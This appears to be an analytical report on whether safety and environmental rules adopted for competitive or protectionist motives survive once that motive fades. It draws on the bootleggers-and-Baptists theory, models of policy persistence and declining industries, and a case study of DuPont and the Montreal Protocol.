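# Do safety rules adopted for competitive or protectionist motives prove durable?

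## What counts as a self-interested safety rule, and what counts as lasting?

Governments adopt safety, environmental and human-rights rules for many reasons, some of which have little to do with those goals. A manufacturer may back a strict product standard because a foreign competitor cannot meet it, or a state may restrict a technology to slow down a rival state. Such rules can still do a great deal of good, and people who care only about that good often help to pass them. It is unclear what happens to a rule once the commercial or strategic reason for it has gone. The question is somewhat urgent for artificial intelligence, since politicians in the United States now argue both for and against AI rules by pointing to China.

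The standard example is the Sunday ban on alcohol sales. Baptists in the American South supported these bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors, the bars and liquor stores, for a day. Bruce Yandle named a theory after the two groups in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), and the phrase now means any coalition in which one group wants a rule for profit and another wants it on principle.

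Yandle, an economist, joined a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to find officials who didn't understand supply and demand, but many knew quite a lot of economics, and some regulated companies were afraid that the economists would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. Yandle concluded that a rule that looks like a mistake may be what somebody wanted, because it protects them from competition, new technology or losses. Since each rule settles an expensive political fight, the winners will resist reform, and Yandle expected large-scale deregulation to be rare unless an outside shock changed what the parties wanted.

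Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) made the stronger claim that "durable social regulation" comes about when both groups demand it. Social regulation here means rules on health, safety and the environment, as opposed to controls on prices. The believers give politicians a reason they can state in public, and they monitor enforcement. The profit-seekers provide money. Yandle thought neither group could produce lasting regulation alone, but the article illustrates this claim without testing it. The two groups don't have to work together. In *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, describes cases where they sued together and others where a company used the moral argument itself.

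The closest thing to a test comes from Arkansas, where Horpedahl (2020), in *Arkansas' Alcohol Fight*, found an almost literal case of bootleggers and Baptists. Many counties there ban alcohol sales, and liquor stores just across the county line owe some of their business to the bans. Horpedahl used ethics filings and local news reports to trace who opposed legalisation. Since 1993, campaigners have needed signatures from 38 per cent of registered voters to force a county vote. Ten of 21 county-wide attempts gathered enough, and all ten won the vote. Campaigns almost always succeeded when neighbouring liquor stores did not spend serious money against them, and churches acting alone often failed to stop them. In the city of Jacksonville, a pastor who could not raise funds from local churches turned to the liquor stores instead.

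This is decent support for Yandle, but 21 cases are not many, and store owners may have spent only where they saw a chance of winning. The evidence also concerns who defends a ban, not who created it. Eighteen Arkansas counties voted to go dry in the two years after 1942, half a century before the campaigns that Horpedahl studied. Some of the stores that pay to defend the bans today may have opened because of bans that other people put in place.

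In this report, a self-interested rule is a safety, environmental or human-rights rule whose decisive support came from parties who expected an economic or geopolitical gain from it, which we call the founding motive. "Decisive" means that without those parties the rule would have failed or passed in a very different form. Yandle's bootleggers, who are said to have supported Sunday bans on liquor sales, do not clearly qualify, because Yandle calls the stories about them "colorful tales" and names no state where their money got such a law passed. The definition leaves open whether a rule is good. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that a rule can exist entirely because of an industry's interests and still leave the public better off than no rule at all.

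### Inferring the motive

Historians have to infer the motive for a rule from who lobbied for it, who gained from it, what its drafters said in private and which exemptions it contains, and each of these can mislead.

Lobbying records are the natural place to begin, but they can mislead about motives. Hacker and Pierson (2002) argue in *Business Power and Social Policy* that a group often supports a bill because it is the least bad outcome on offer. A company that expects to lose may endorse a mild law to head off a harsh one, and its endorsement can later be mistaken for enthusiasm. Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, found this in the history of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly that Congress passed in 1965. A representative of the National Association of Manufacturers had written that industry could strongly support a major part of the bill,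 and Republicans friendly to business voted for it in large numbers. Yet the papers of the business groups and their allies in Congress show that they did not want the programme. They promoted more limited alternatives once it looked likely to pass. Broockman's remedy is to compare what the same people said at different times and to different audiences. A position that appears only when defeat is near is probably tactical. Companies can also keep quiet about a rule they are glad to have.

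George Stigler, the Chicago economist behind the modern economic theory of regulation, proposed deducing a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss object that every rule shifts income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. For example, Minnesota had banned Sunday liquor sales since 1935 when WPR reported, in *Minnesota Legislature Poised To Allow First Sunday Liquor Sales*, that two of the biggest liquor stores in Superior, Wisconsin, stood at the foot of the bridges to Duluth. The ban had been good for their business, but that would be a poor reason to infer that Superior's shopkeepers were behind the Minnesota law.

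Sometimes firms benefit from a rule only because it has reshaped their industry. Firms that the rule hurts shrink or close, firms that it suits expand, and a generation later the industry as a whole appears to favour it. Hacker and Pierson warn against assuming that such support existed when the rule was first debated. A dispute over the federal limits on cotton dust shows how easily this happens. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had paid to comply, and presumed that they valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the firms would also have stopped asking because of inertia, the many points at which American politics can block a change, or public support for the limits.

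Their standard for alleging capture, the bending of regulation to an industry's ends, has three parts. The accuser must give an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry acted deliberately and strongly enough to have caused much of the shift. The last part is the one that matters for a founding motive, because a party must have expected to gain from the rule and acted on that expectation before it passed.

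Even private letters, which seem to be the best evidence of motive, have not settled these arguments. The most famous dates from 1892, when Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission created by the Act satisfied the public's wish for supervision of the railroads, while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads controlled their regulator. Carpenter and Moss observe that it records only the prediction of one man with a stake in the matter. Because it was written after the Act passed, it helps explain why a railroad might want to keep the law, but it is hardly evidence of why Congress passed it. In the debate over welfare programmes, the political scientist Peter Swenson cites private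 communications and meetings as evidence that businesses wanted the programmes, but Broockman holds that even persuasive archives need checking against what the same people said on other occasions.

Exemptions and other drafting details are better evidence in one respect, because they are part of the rule itself. In his 1999 article, Yandle treats them as the main clue. Bootleggers, for example, want a ban on Sunday sales but not on Sunday drinking. In 1977 Congress required scrubbers, expensive equipment for cleaning smoke, at every new coal-fired power plant, even those burning cleaner coal. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states celebrated, as did most environmental groups, while miners of cleaner western coal lost much of their advantage. Yandle is also suspicious of rules that are stricter for new factories than for old ones.

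But an exemption can have an innocent explanation. In 2009 Congress banned flavoured cigarettes to discourage young people from smoking, but exempted menthol. Menthol cigarettes come mostly from American factories, while clove cigarettes, which were banned, come mostly from Indonesia. Indonesia challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization, in a dispute described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Tobacco Control Act's Ban of Clove Cigarettes and the WTO* (2012). The United States argued that menthol made up over a quarter of all the cigarettes Americans smoked, and that banning it suddenly would create a black market and overwhelm the health system with people in withdrawal. The WTO's appeal judges rejected this argument, reasoning that menthol masks the harshness of smoke just as clove does, and that people addicted to nicotine could still have bought ordinary cigarettes.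 They did accept that curbing youth smoking was a legitimate aim. The ruling concerned the unequal treatment of similar products, so it did not settle why Congress exempted menthol. Even if the exemption was protectionist, that would not make the whole ban protectionist.

Nearly every case is mixed in this way. Calling a rule mainly self-interested means judging that it would not have passed without the people who stood to gain, and informed people will sometimes disagree. The judgement is safest when several kinds of evidence agree and all of them date from before the decision. Dudley's account of American hazardous-waste law comes close to meeting this standard. A trade association of waste-treatment companies supplied information to the Senate staff who wrote the 1984 statute, then pressed the Environmental Protection Agency for the strictest treatment standards. A standard based on the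 risk at each site would have let some waste go untreated. The agency instead issued an absolute ban on land disposal, which sent the business to the association's members. The lobbying, the gain and the details of the rule all suggest self-interest. Even so, environmentalists wanted the same ban, and Dudley, who thought cost-benefit analysis should have decided the matter, is not a neutral source.

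### Five outcomes

A safety rule is durable if it is still in force, and still enforced, after the motive for adopting it has faded. By then, the rule may have been kept, spread, repurposed, hollowed out or repealed. A rule is kept if the government maintains roughly its original reach and penalties, and it has spread if other governments have copied it. It is repurposed if officials or campaigners keep it in force for an aim its authors did not have. It is hollowed out if it remains law but its enforcement, penalties or coverage have shrunk. Combinations are fairly common. For example, a rule can spread abroad while its home country stops enforcing it.

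A rule counts as repurposed only if its aim changes, not just the argument for it. Yandle recounts how members of Congress from oil-producing states attacked the federal subsidy for corn-based ethanol in the late 1990s. The corn growers responded by promoting ethanol as a help against global warming, and the subsidy survived. This was not repurposing, because the corn growers were still collecting the money and the founding motive had not faded.

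Hollowing out is the easiest outcome to miss, because a rule's text may not show how well it is enforced. By 1929 six American states had passed old-age pension laws, but reformers had won these laws by agreeing to let each county decide whether to take part. Hacker and Pierson report that roughly 1,000 people in the entire country received old-age assistance that year, at a total cost of about $200,000. Those laws were hollow from the start, but a strong law can also become hollow without being amended. Text and enforcement therefore need to be judged separately, the text by its amendments, exemptions and scope, and enforcement by inspections, prosecutions, fines and the regulator's staff and budget. Yandle's theory gives some reason to expect a gap between the two, because repeal takes a public vote, while cutting the inspection budget attracts much less attention.

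### Dating the end of a motive

Judging durability also requires saying when the founding motive faded. Yandle's 1983 article lists four changes that can weaken the demand for a rule, and they serve reasonably well as markers. New technology can make the protected business obsolete or turn its protection into a constraint. Population can shift. The prices of labour, materials or capital can change unexpectedly. New information can persuade the public that a rule's costs to them exceed its benefits. Yandle's clearest example is AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. Microwave and satellite links overtook its wires, and the markets that regulation closed to the company came to look more profitable than the one it protected.

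Sales figures, import shares, plant closures and lobbying budgets can show when the motive behind a rule faded. The date has to come from records like these. If we inferred that the motive had faded because the rule fell, we couldn't then use the faded motive to explain the fall. A lack of foreign competition doesn't prove that the motive is gone, because the rule itself may be keeping competitors out, in which case the domestic industry still benefits from it. Motives seldom end on a particular date, so a range of years is often more accurate.

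A rule's age does not show that it is durable if the motive for adopting it still operates, because we cannot tell whether the rule would survive without that motive. Some bans on alcohol sales have lasted for decades, for example, but liquor stores were still defending them in the 2010s. In 2013 the Minnesota House voted 106 to 21 against lifting the state's ban on Sunday sales, and MPR News, in *Minnesota House rejects bid to lift ban on Sunday alcohol sales* (2013), reported opponents' argument that liquor store owners did not want the change. Indiana's liquor stores were fighting for their state's Sunday ban the same year, according to KUNC's *Guess Who's Fighting to Keep Indiana Dry on Sundays* (2013). When Arkansas held a statewide vote in 2014 on ending its local bans, the Los Angeles Times (2014) found the owner of a county-line liquor store dreading the loss of customers from as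 far as 60 miles away. Opponents raised about $2.4 million and supporters about $0.6 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Arkansas Alcoholic Beverage Initiative (2014)*. Convenience-store chains were among the largest donors in favour, so there was commercial money on both sides.

Early repeal can be just as uninformative. On the last day of the Obama administration, the Department of Agriculture issued animal-welfare conditions for meat and eggs sold as organic. It withdrew them under the next president. Dudley writes that most of the supporters who fought to keep the conditions were organic producers, who still expected to gain from them when they were withdrawn.

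## Why would a rule outlive the interest behind it?

Liquor stores in Arkansas spend money to defend dry counties because the bans still bring them customers. It is harder to predict what happens to a rule once it no longer benefits the people who wanted it. Economists and political scientists have several theories, which give different answers. The economists were mostly thinking of tariffs and subsidies, so their theories need some adjustment to fit safety rules.

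### Who gains and who pays

Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, argued from a set of environmental cases that regulation works best when it tangibly benefits the firms it regulates. In these situations, which they call "Stiglerian", the firms lobby for the rule and gain from it, the costs are spread thinly over many other people, and the rule tends to be stable. They studied the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, among other cases, and Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, later argued that the treaty offered the chemical company DuPont new and more profitable markets. In an "Olsonian" situation, the benefits go to many people and the costs fall on a few. Those few fight the rule harder than the many defend it, so the rule tends to be unstable.

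Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) claims that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". An industry can ask the state for a subsidy, limits on new competitors, fixed prices, or measures against substitutes, as when butter producers want to suppress margarine. Stigler thought that most industries would rather have rules than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry.

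Stigler's best evidence concerns trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight, which protected both the roads and the railroads. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. States set looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, roads were better, and railroads specialised in long hauls that trucks could not yet take from them. A second test, on the dates when states began to license barbers, dentists and other occupations, gave weak results, as more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant.

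Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but his claim is still too strong. A ProMarket essay published fifty years after his article lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, has offered a less absolute version, in which a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). For example, drug companies in the United States must prove that a new drug is safe and effective, and a big established company can bear the cost of doing so more easily than a small one.

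Mancur Olson's theory explains why small groups often prevail over large ones. In *Collective Action*, Olson (2008) describes farmers who would all gain from a tariff on their crop. Each farmer will get the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the organisation that lobbies for it, and his dues alone will hardly affect the outcome, so he has no selfish reason to pay. If ten identical firms share a benefit, each gets a tenth of whatever its own lobbying achieves, but if a million people share it, each gets only a millionth. Large groups organise only when they can reward members who contribute or punish those who don't, as unions do when they make membership a condition of employment. Olson points out that no major country has a consumers' organisation to which most consumers belong, and people who breathe slightly cleaner air are in much the same position. One dominant firm, however,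 may gain so much from a rule that it will pay for all the lobbying itself, even though its smaller rivals benefit without contributing.

Oye and Maxwell propose compensating the losers in Olsonian situations, which gives them a reason to accept the rule. In an earlier version of their argument, *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests* (1993), they more bluntly call this "buying off powerful potential losers". They also concede there that Stiglerian rules may protect the environment at the expense of consumers and would-be competitors.

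A rule can move from one of these categories to the other over time. If an industry's profits from a rule disappear while its costs continue, the industry becomes one of the concentrated losers. How much it then wants repeal depends on the kind of cost. Repeal would immediately save money for a firm that pays extra for safer materials every year, but it wouldn't recover what a firm had already spent on a single large purchase of equipment.

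### Investment as a reason to keep a rule

Coate and Morris built a theory on that kind of spending in *Policy Persistence* (1995), later published in the *American Economic Review* (Morris and Coate 1999). They start from a flaw in the usual explanation that policies last because their beneficiaries organise to defend them. Farmers strong enough to keep a subsidy were presumably strong enough to win it, and would have it today even if it had not existed yesterday. To show that a policy lasts because it was introduced, one has to show what its introduction changed.

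In their model, a single firm chooses between two lines of business, A and B, in each of two periods. It earns a profit of *a* in A. In B it earns *b* if a government policy favours that business, and much less if not. Switching between them costs *s*. The profit differences are large enough that the firm would pay *s* to move to B when the policy is in force and to move back to A when it is not.

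At the start of the second period, the firm can offer a politician a contribution in return for the policy. The most it will offer depends on where it is:

- If the firm is still in A, the policy is worth *b* − *s* − *a*, because the firm would have to pay to move before it could profit.
- If the firm has already moved to B, the policy is worth *b* + *s* − *a*, because losing it would force the firm to pay to move back.

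The move has therefore raised the firm's offer by 2*s*. It has also lowered the contribution the politician would need to keep the policy, because the politician also cares about the country's total wealth, and dropping the policy would now waste *s* on a move back to A. When politicians are only partly swayed by contributions, these changes can decide whether the policy survives.

The firm foresees this when it chooses its business in the first period. Over a range of values, it enters B only if the policy is already in place, and the policy exists in the second period only if it existed in the first. This range widens as the switching cost rises, and if switching is free, the past has no effect.

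A temporary reason can thus produce a lasting policy. Coate and Morris allow for a public benefit that exists only in the first period, and the policy can outlast it. A politician who foresees this may reject a policy that would help everyone for a few years. Outside pressure can have lasting effects for the same reason. Suppose a lender such as the World Bank lends to a country on condition that it drop the policy for one period. The firm moves to A and is then no longer willing to pay enough to bring the policy back. In *Policy Conditionality*, Coate and Morris add that such conditions have a long-run effect only where reforms tend to persist.

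The model relies on strong assumptions. In the model, only the firm lobbies, because the policy costs each citizen too little to be worth organising over. If citizens did organise, they could outbid the firm. Where several firms benefit, each may leave the lobbying to the others, and the policy can lapse even though they would all like to keep it. Coate and Morris do not test their theory on cases.

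Invented numbers show how the argument would apply to a self-interested rule. Suppose supporters must value the rule at more than 10 both to pass it and to prevent its repeal. The firms that would profit value it at 6. A temporary rivalry with another country adds 5, and the firms later make investments that raise the value they place on it from 6 to 12.

| Stage | Value to the firms | Added by the rivalry | Total | Result |
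|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rivalry | 6 | 0 | 6 | The rule cannot pass |
| Rivalry begins | 6 | 5 | 11 | The rule passes |
| Firms invest | 12 | 5 | 17 | The rule stays |
| Rivalry ends | 12 | 0 | 12 | The rule stays |
| Investment wears out | 6 | 0 | 6 | Opponents can repeal the rule |

The rule could not have passed without the rivalry, but by the time the rivalry ended, the firms' own stake was enough to block repeal. If the rivalry had ended before the firms invested, support would have dropped from 11 to 6 and the rule would have been vulnerable to repeal immediately.

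The last row goes beyond Coate and Morris's model, which has only two periods and so leaves no time for anything to wear out. The rule would become vulnerable long before the equipment was useless. If the extra 6 declines evenly over ten years, and the rivalry is already over, support falls to 10 after about three years and four months. The firms could prevent this by replacing worn equipment, but they will do so only if they expect the rule to last. Their expectations are partly self-fulfilling, because firms that expect repeal will stop investing, which makes repeal easier.

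A company's reason to defend a safety rule also depends on what it bought in response to the rule. A company that built a factory for a safer substitute may lose its customers if the government lifts a ban on the older, cheaper product. A company that put a filter on its chimney loses nothing directly when filters become optional, but a newcomer who can do without one may undercut it, so it still has some reason to defend the rule, though a weaker one. If it merely stops complaining, the cause may be inertia, as with the cotton-dust limits.

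Coate and Morris mention several other reasons why a policy might last. People may fight harder to keep a benefit than they would have fought to get it. Once a policy exists, its beneficiaries can see who else gains, which makes it easier for them to organise. And a policy often stays in place unless several parties agree to change it.

### What happens as an industry declines

Models of declining industries suggest that an industry's protection shrinks along with the industry. The economist Arye Hillman asked in 1982 how a government would treat an industry that was declining because of imports. In his approach, as Ethier (2011) explains in *The Political-Support View of Protection*, a government wants as much political support as it can get, and that support depends on both the industry's profits and consumers' welfare. Raising a tariff gains support from the industry but loses it from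 consumers, so the government stops where a further increase would lose as much support as it gained. Hillman showed that when the world price falls, the government offers some protection, but not enough to offset the industry's whole loss, so the industry keeps shrinking.

James Cassing and Hillman took this further in 1986 with a model in which the tariff depends on the size of the industry's workforce. In Brainard and Verdier's description (*The Political Economy of Declining Industries*, 1993), workers leave gradually until a certain point, when the government abruptly ends the protection and the industry collapses. By analogy, a safety rule adopted out of self-interest should weaken as the industry behind it loses plants and employees.

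Brainard and Verdier accept that a smaller industry gets a lower tariff, but they doubt the sudden collapse in Cassing and Hillman's model, which came from a bend in an assumed curve relating the workforce to the tariff. Brainard and Verdier instead derive the tariff from bargaining between the industry and a politician. A tariff lets firms put off cutting capacity, and the capacity they keep gives them more reason to lobby, so a higher tariff now leads to a higher tariff later. In their model, the industry contracts ever more slowly and never fully adjusts. A collapse requires a further assumption, such as a fixed cost of lobbying that a small industry could no longer justify.

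Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud (2002), in *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying*, argue that declining industries lobby harder than growing ones. When a growing industry wins a favour from the government, newcomers enter and compete the extra profit away. Few people want to build a new plant in a declining industry, so the existing firms keep what they win. The history of tariffs largely supports this. The most protected sectors in the United States and Europe, among them farming, textiles, footwear and steel, have been in decline for decades. A study of Germany from 1880 to 1978 linked above-trend income growth to reductions in protection. Decline alone doesn't guarantee help, however. The real wages of unskilled American workers fell substantially in the 1980s, but according to Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud, the government supported only a small subset of them, in well-organised sectors such as clothing.

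These findings are compatible if they describe different stages of an industry's decline. An industry may defend a rule hardest early on, while it still has factories to protect and money to spend, and lose the rule when hardly any firms are left. Safety rules also differ from tariffs because they usually have supporters who never expected to profit. An industry's decline can remove the money spent defending a rule while leaving the moral case for it intact. If Yandle is right that lasting regulation needs both supporters who profit and supporters with moral reasons, such a rule is unlikely to last.

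### Survival without profit

The economic models all assume that a rule lasts only while somebody gains financially from it. Political scientists have described two ways a rule can last after those gains end.

Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen, in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), call the redirection of an existing institution to new purposes "conversion." Creating an agency or a legal power is expensive and politically difficult, but people who could not create one may still be able to take over one that exists. Legislators often make this easier without meaning to, because they cannot foresee every use of a law, and the compromises needed to pass it tend to leave vague wording that later officials and judges can read in their own way.

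Thelen's main example is vocational training in Germany. In 1897 the imperial government gave organisations of independent craftsmen the power to regulate apprenticeships, partly because it hoped that a secure class of small craftsmen would counter the socialist labour movement. Trade unions fought for decades to gain a say in training and eventually helped to run the system, which became one of the foundations of their cooperation with employers.

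Not every rule is easy to convert to a new purpose. A general power to inspect factories or stop shipments at the border has many possible uses, but a ban on one product from one country is of little use to anyone with a different aim. Conversion also requires a new group with enough influence to take over the rule, and that group may be no more public-spirited than the rule's original backers.

Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink describe a different process in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), which covers eleven countries. A government represses its opponents, and campaigners at home and abroad publicise the abuses. At first the government denies that outsiders have any right to judge it. If the pressure continues, it makes tactical concessions, perhaps releasing some prisoners or signing a treaty, to recover foreign aid or quieten its critics. Even if it does not intend to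 keep its promises, it has now conceded that the standard applies to it, and its opponents can organise around that concession and quote the government's own words. Officials who used to dispute the rule end up arguing about whether they broke it. In the last two stages, the government writes the standard into law and then comes to obey it routinely.

That final step is the least certain. *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013), a follow-up volume by the same three scholars, pays much more attention to why some governments commit and never comply. A government may lack control over its territory or police, or it may depend too little on foreign money and approval to care about criticism.

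If a government adopted a rule to please its manufacturers but defended it in public on moral grounds, campaigners could hold it to those grounds after the manufacturers lose interest. The cases behind this argument involve governments under pressure to stop abuses, but the same logic could extend to these rules. The Baptists in Yandle's coalition could then defend a rule without the bootleggers' money, provided that the government still cares about looking consistent.

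### What each account predicts

The accounts differ most visibly over who is likely to defend a rule against repeal. If Oye and Maxwell are right that stability depends on benefits to the regulated, companies that lobbied for a rule while they profited from it should oppose it or fall silent soon after the profit ends. The rule should then weaken unless the government compensates them.

Coate and Morris's argument implies that the original firms should keep defending the rule after the rivalry or foreign competition has passed, and that those that invested the most in it should fight hardest. Rules that required little investment should be repealed sooner. If the extension about wear is right, attempts at repeal should begin to succeed around the time that plants and equipment need replacing.

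If the declining-industry view is right, employment and plant numbers should fall before enforcement does, and the rule should not remain in full force for decades after the last protected factory has closed. A burst of lobbying early in the decline would fit Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's account, and a sudden repeal would fit Cassing and Hillman's.

If a rule has survived by being converted to a new purpose, we would expect its defenders to have changed. The industry that first sought the rule will be absent from the debate or even opposed to it, while an agency or campaign with another aim defends the rule and applies it to cases its drafters never discussed. If an insincere commitment has become binding, we would expect critics to quote the government's own earlier statements, and the government to dispute the facts while accepting the principle. We would also expect compliance to come some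 years after the promise and to be weakest where campaigners are weak.

A rule may also survive because nobody has bothered to repeal it. In that case, it should have few active defenders of any kind, and signs of neglect are likely to appear in its enforcement budget before they appear in its text.

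## What happens when industry goes on profiting from the rule?

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam, destroy that layer. The world has almost entirely stopped making them, under a treaty that earned money for some of the companies it regulated. If Oye and Maxwell are right that rules last when they benefit the regulated, the rule against CFCs should have been very stable. The same treaty covers a farm chemical whose users gained nothing from giving it up, and a newer family of refrigerants that American manufacturers asked Congress to restrict.

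### DuPont changes sides

In the mid-1970s the American company DuPont owned more than half of the country's capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had proposed that chlorine from CFCs could break down ozone. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but it also urged Congress to wait two or three years for that research, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. A spokesman said CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year and 200,000 jobs.

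Consumers acted before Congress did. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would remove CFCs from its spray cans, other large companies followed, and the federal government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. European governments did not impose a similar ban, so European producers kept their aerosol business, while DuPont and its American rivals lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market. The American producers had too many factories, and the real price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade.

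In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the limits beyond aerosols. DuPont helped set up a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. The pressure for regulation soon eased, because new scientific reports lowered the estimated loss of ozone to 2 to 4 per cent and the Reagan administration had little interest in more regulation. DuPont then stopped funding its research on substitutes.

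British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. The following June, two DuPont scientists began reviewing the evidence and concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. DuPont publicly backed international limits in September 1986. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised members to halve their production by the end of the century. In March 1988 an international scientific panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by as much as 6 per cent in winter. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

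### Profit or science?

Governments signed the treaty six months before the 1988 announcement, so the announcement cannot explain why they signed, though DuPont's shift in 1986 might. Some accounts still treat the announcement as the turning point. Grey (2017), in *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection*, writes that DuPont and the other large producers opposed regulation until the month of the announcement. The 1988 decision is more relevant to the London agreement of June 1990, in which the treaty's members replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000.

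The case that profit was a motive is strong. The two most widely used CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the engineering skill to make them. Customers would not pay those prices while CFCs were freely available, so the new market depended on government action. DuPont came close to admitting this. The *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon–Ozone–Greenhouse Issues* (1986) stated that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentives needed to commercialise alternatives. When the company announced its phase-out, the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* valued the market at stake at $2.7 billion a year and named DuPont as the leader in developing substitutes.

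Grey models how this could work. Two identical firms each decide whether to pay for a clean technology, and the government then sets an emissions tax, which the firms can influence by lobbying. A firm that has invested wants a high tax, because the tax drives customers away from its rival. Under some conditions, the firm invests only because it can lobby, and the government can act only because the firm supports it. In Coate and Morris's model, by contrast, the investment comes after the rule and helps to preserve it. DuPont fits both models in part. It had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s but sped up their commercialisation after the London agreement. Grey's model does not establish the motives of DuPont's managers, and Grey claims only that profit was probably one of them.

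DuPont said it acted because of the science. An executive, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. The speed of the decision partly supports his account, but a rival producer, ICI, saw it as a predictable step, and DuPont had been moving towards substitutes for two years. Science alone does not explain the 1986 shift either. DuPont organised against regulation when the National Academy of Sciences predicted a 16 per cent loss of ozone, shortly before the EPA's 1980 proposal. It accepted limits in 1986, while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the Antarctic hole.

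Profit alone is also a weak explanation for DuPont's support. CFCs were already a poor business in the early 1980s, when DuPont abandoned its research on substitutes. The main change was political. The ozone hole frightened the public, and DuPont's environmental manager and the Alliance's director both expected strict American rules unless the industry acted first. A treaty would at least bind European producers too, and it was milder than the EPA's proposal to phase out CFCs within ten years. DuPont preferred twenty or thirty. Its position partly resembles the reluctant support that Hacker and Pierson warn against mistaking for enthusiasm.

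Most plausibly, the ozone hole made regulation likely, the prospect of selling substitutes made DuPont willing to support it, and later science made it much stricter. Maxwell and Briscoe likewise consider political pressure, scientific knowledge and economic incentives all necessary. The Montreal Protocol is probably a self-interested rule, but nobody can be certain how it would have fared without the producers.

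DuPont could not control the regulation it had helped to start. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs in 1990 and limited hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), less damaging substitutes that DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40 per cent of future demand. Electronics manufacturers stopped using the most profitable CFC without waiting for DuPont's replacement. They cleaned circuit boards with water-based solutions or redesigned the process so the boards needed no cleaning. Falkner (2005) argues that such companies, which used CFCs but did not make them, became more important as governments carried out the treaty. DuPont, meanwhile, had committed to substitutes and in 1991 encouraged the EPA to speed up the phase-out.

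### Membership and results

A country outside the treaty could have gone on making cheap CFCs and selling them to everyone else. The drafters tried to prevent this by restricting trade. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members. Later provisions also barred members from exporting CFCs to non-members and from importing non-members' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could escape the restrictions only by showing that it complied with the treaty's limits.

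Most of the world's CFC producers were in countries that joined early, so a country without its own factories risked losing its supply by staying out. A country that exported refrigerators or cars risked losing its customers. Both risks grew with each new member. South Korea, which exported both products, joined in 1992. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, but only after the London meeting had created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change, so it is hard to say how much the trade restrictions contributed. By 2009 every member of the United Nations belonged to the treaty.

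Developing countries also had more time to phase out the chemicals. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace critique of the company, notes that the rules allowed those countries to use CFCs until 2010 and HCFCs until 2040. It describes this as a favour to the chemical industry, which could keep selling "obsolete technologies" there.

World production of CFCs nevertheless fell from more than a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s to almost nothing by 2010. At least one serious breach has occurred since. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, used in insulating foam, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions dropped again after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers.

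The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. A 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. American government scientists ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fifth smallest since 1992, although the size in any one year depends partly on the weather.

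### The exemptions for methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests, weeds and diseases before planting. It also destroys ozone, and in 1997 the treaty's members agreed that industrialised countries would stop using it by 2005. They allowed exemptions for "critical uses" with no technically and economically feasible alternative. American law had required an end in 2001, but Congress changed it in 1998 to match the treaty's date.

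Strawberry growers in California and tomato growers in Florida had no reason to welcome the ban on methyl bromide. The alternatives tended to cost more, work less well or face restrictions of their own, and growers in Mexico, which counted as a developing country, could use methyl bromide until 2015. The American growers might not have profited from a substitute even if its manufacturer did.

The United States therefore asked for exemptions every year for more than a decade:

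| Year | US critical-use exemption (tonnes) | Share of 1991 consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | about 9,550 | 37% |
| 2010 | about 3,230 | 13% |
| 2016 | about 235 | 1% |

The exemption for 2016 was the last one for strawberries. Treatments of traded goods to stop pests crossing borders remain outside the ban altogether.

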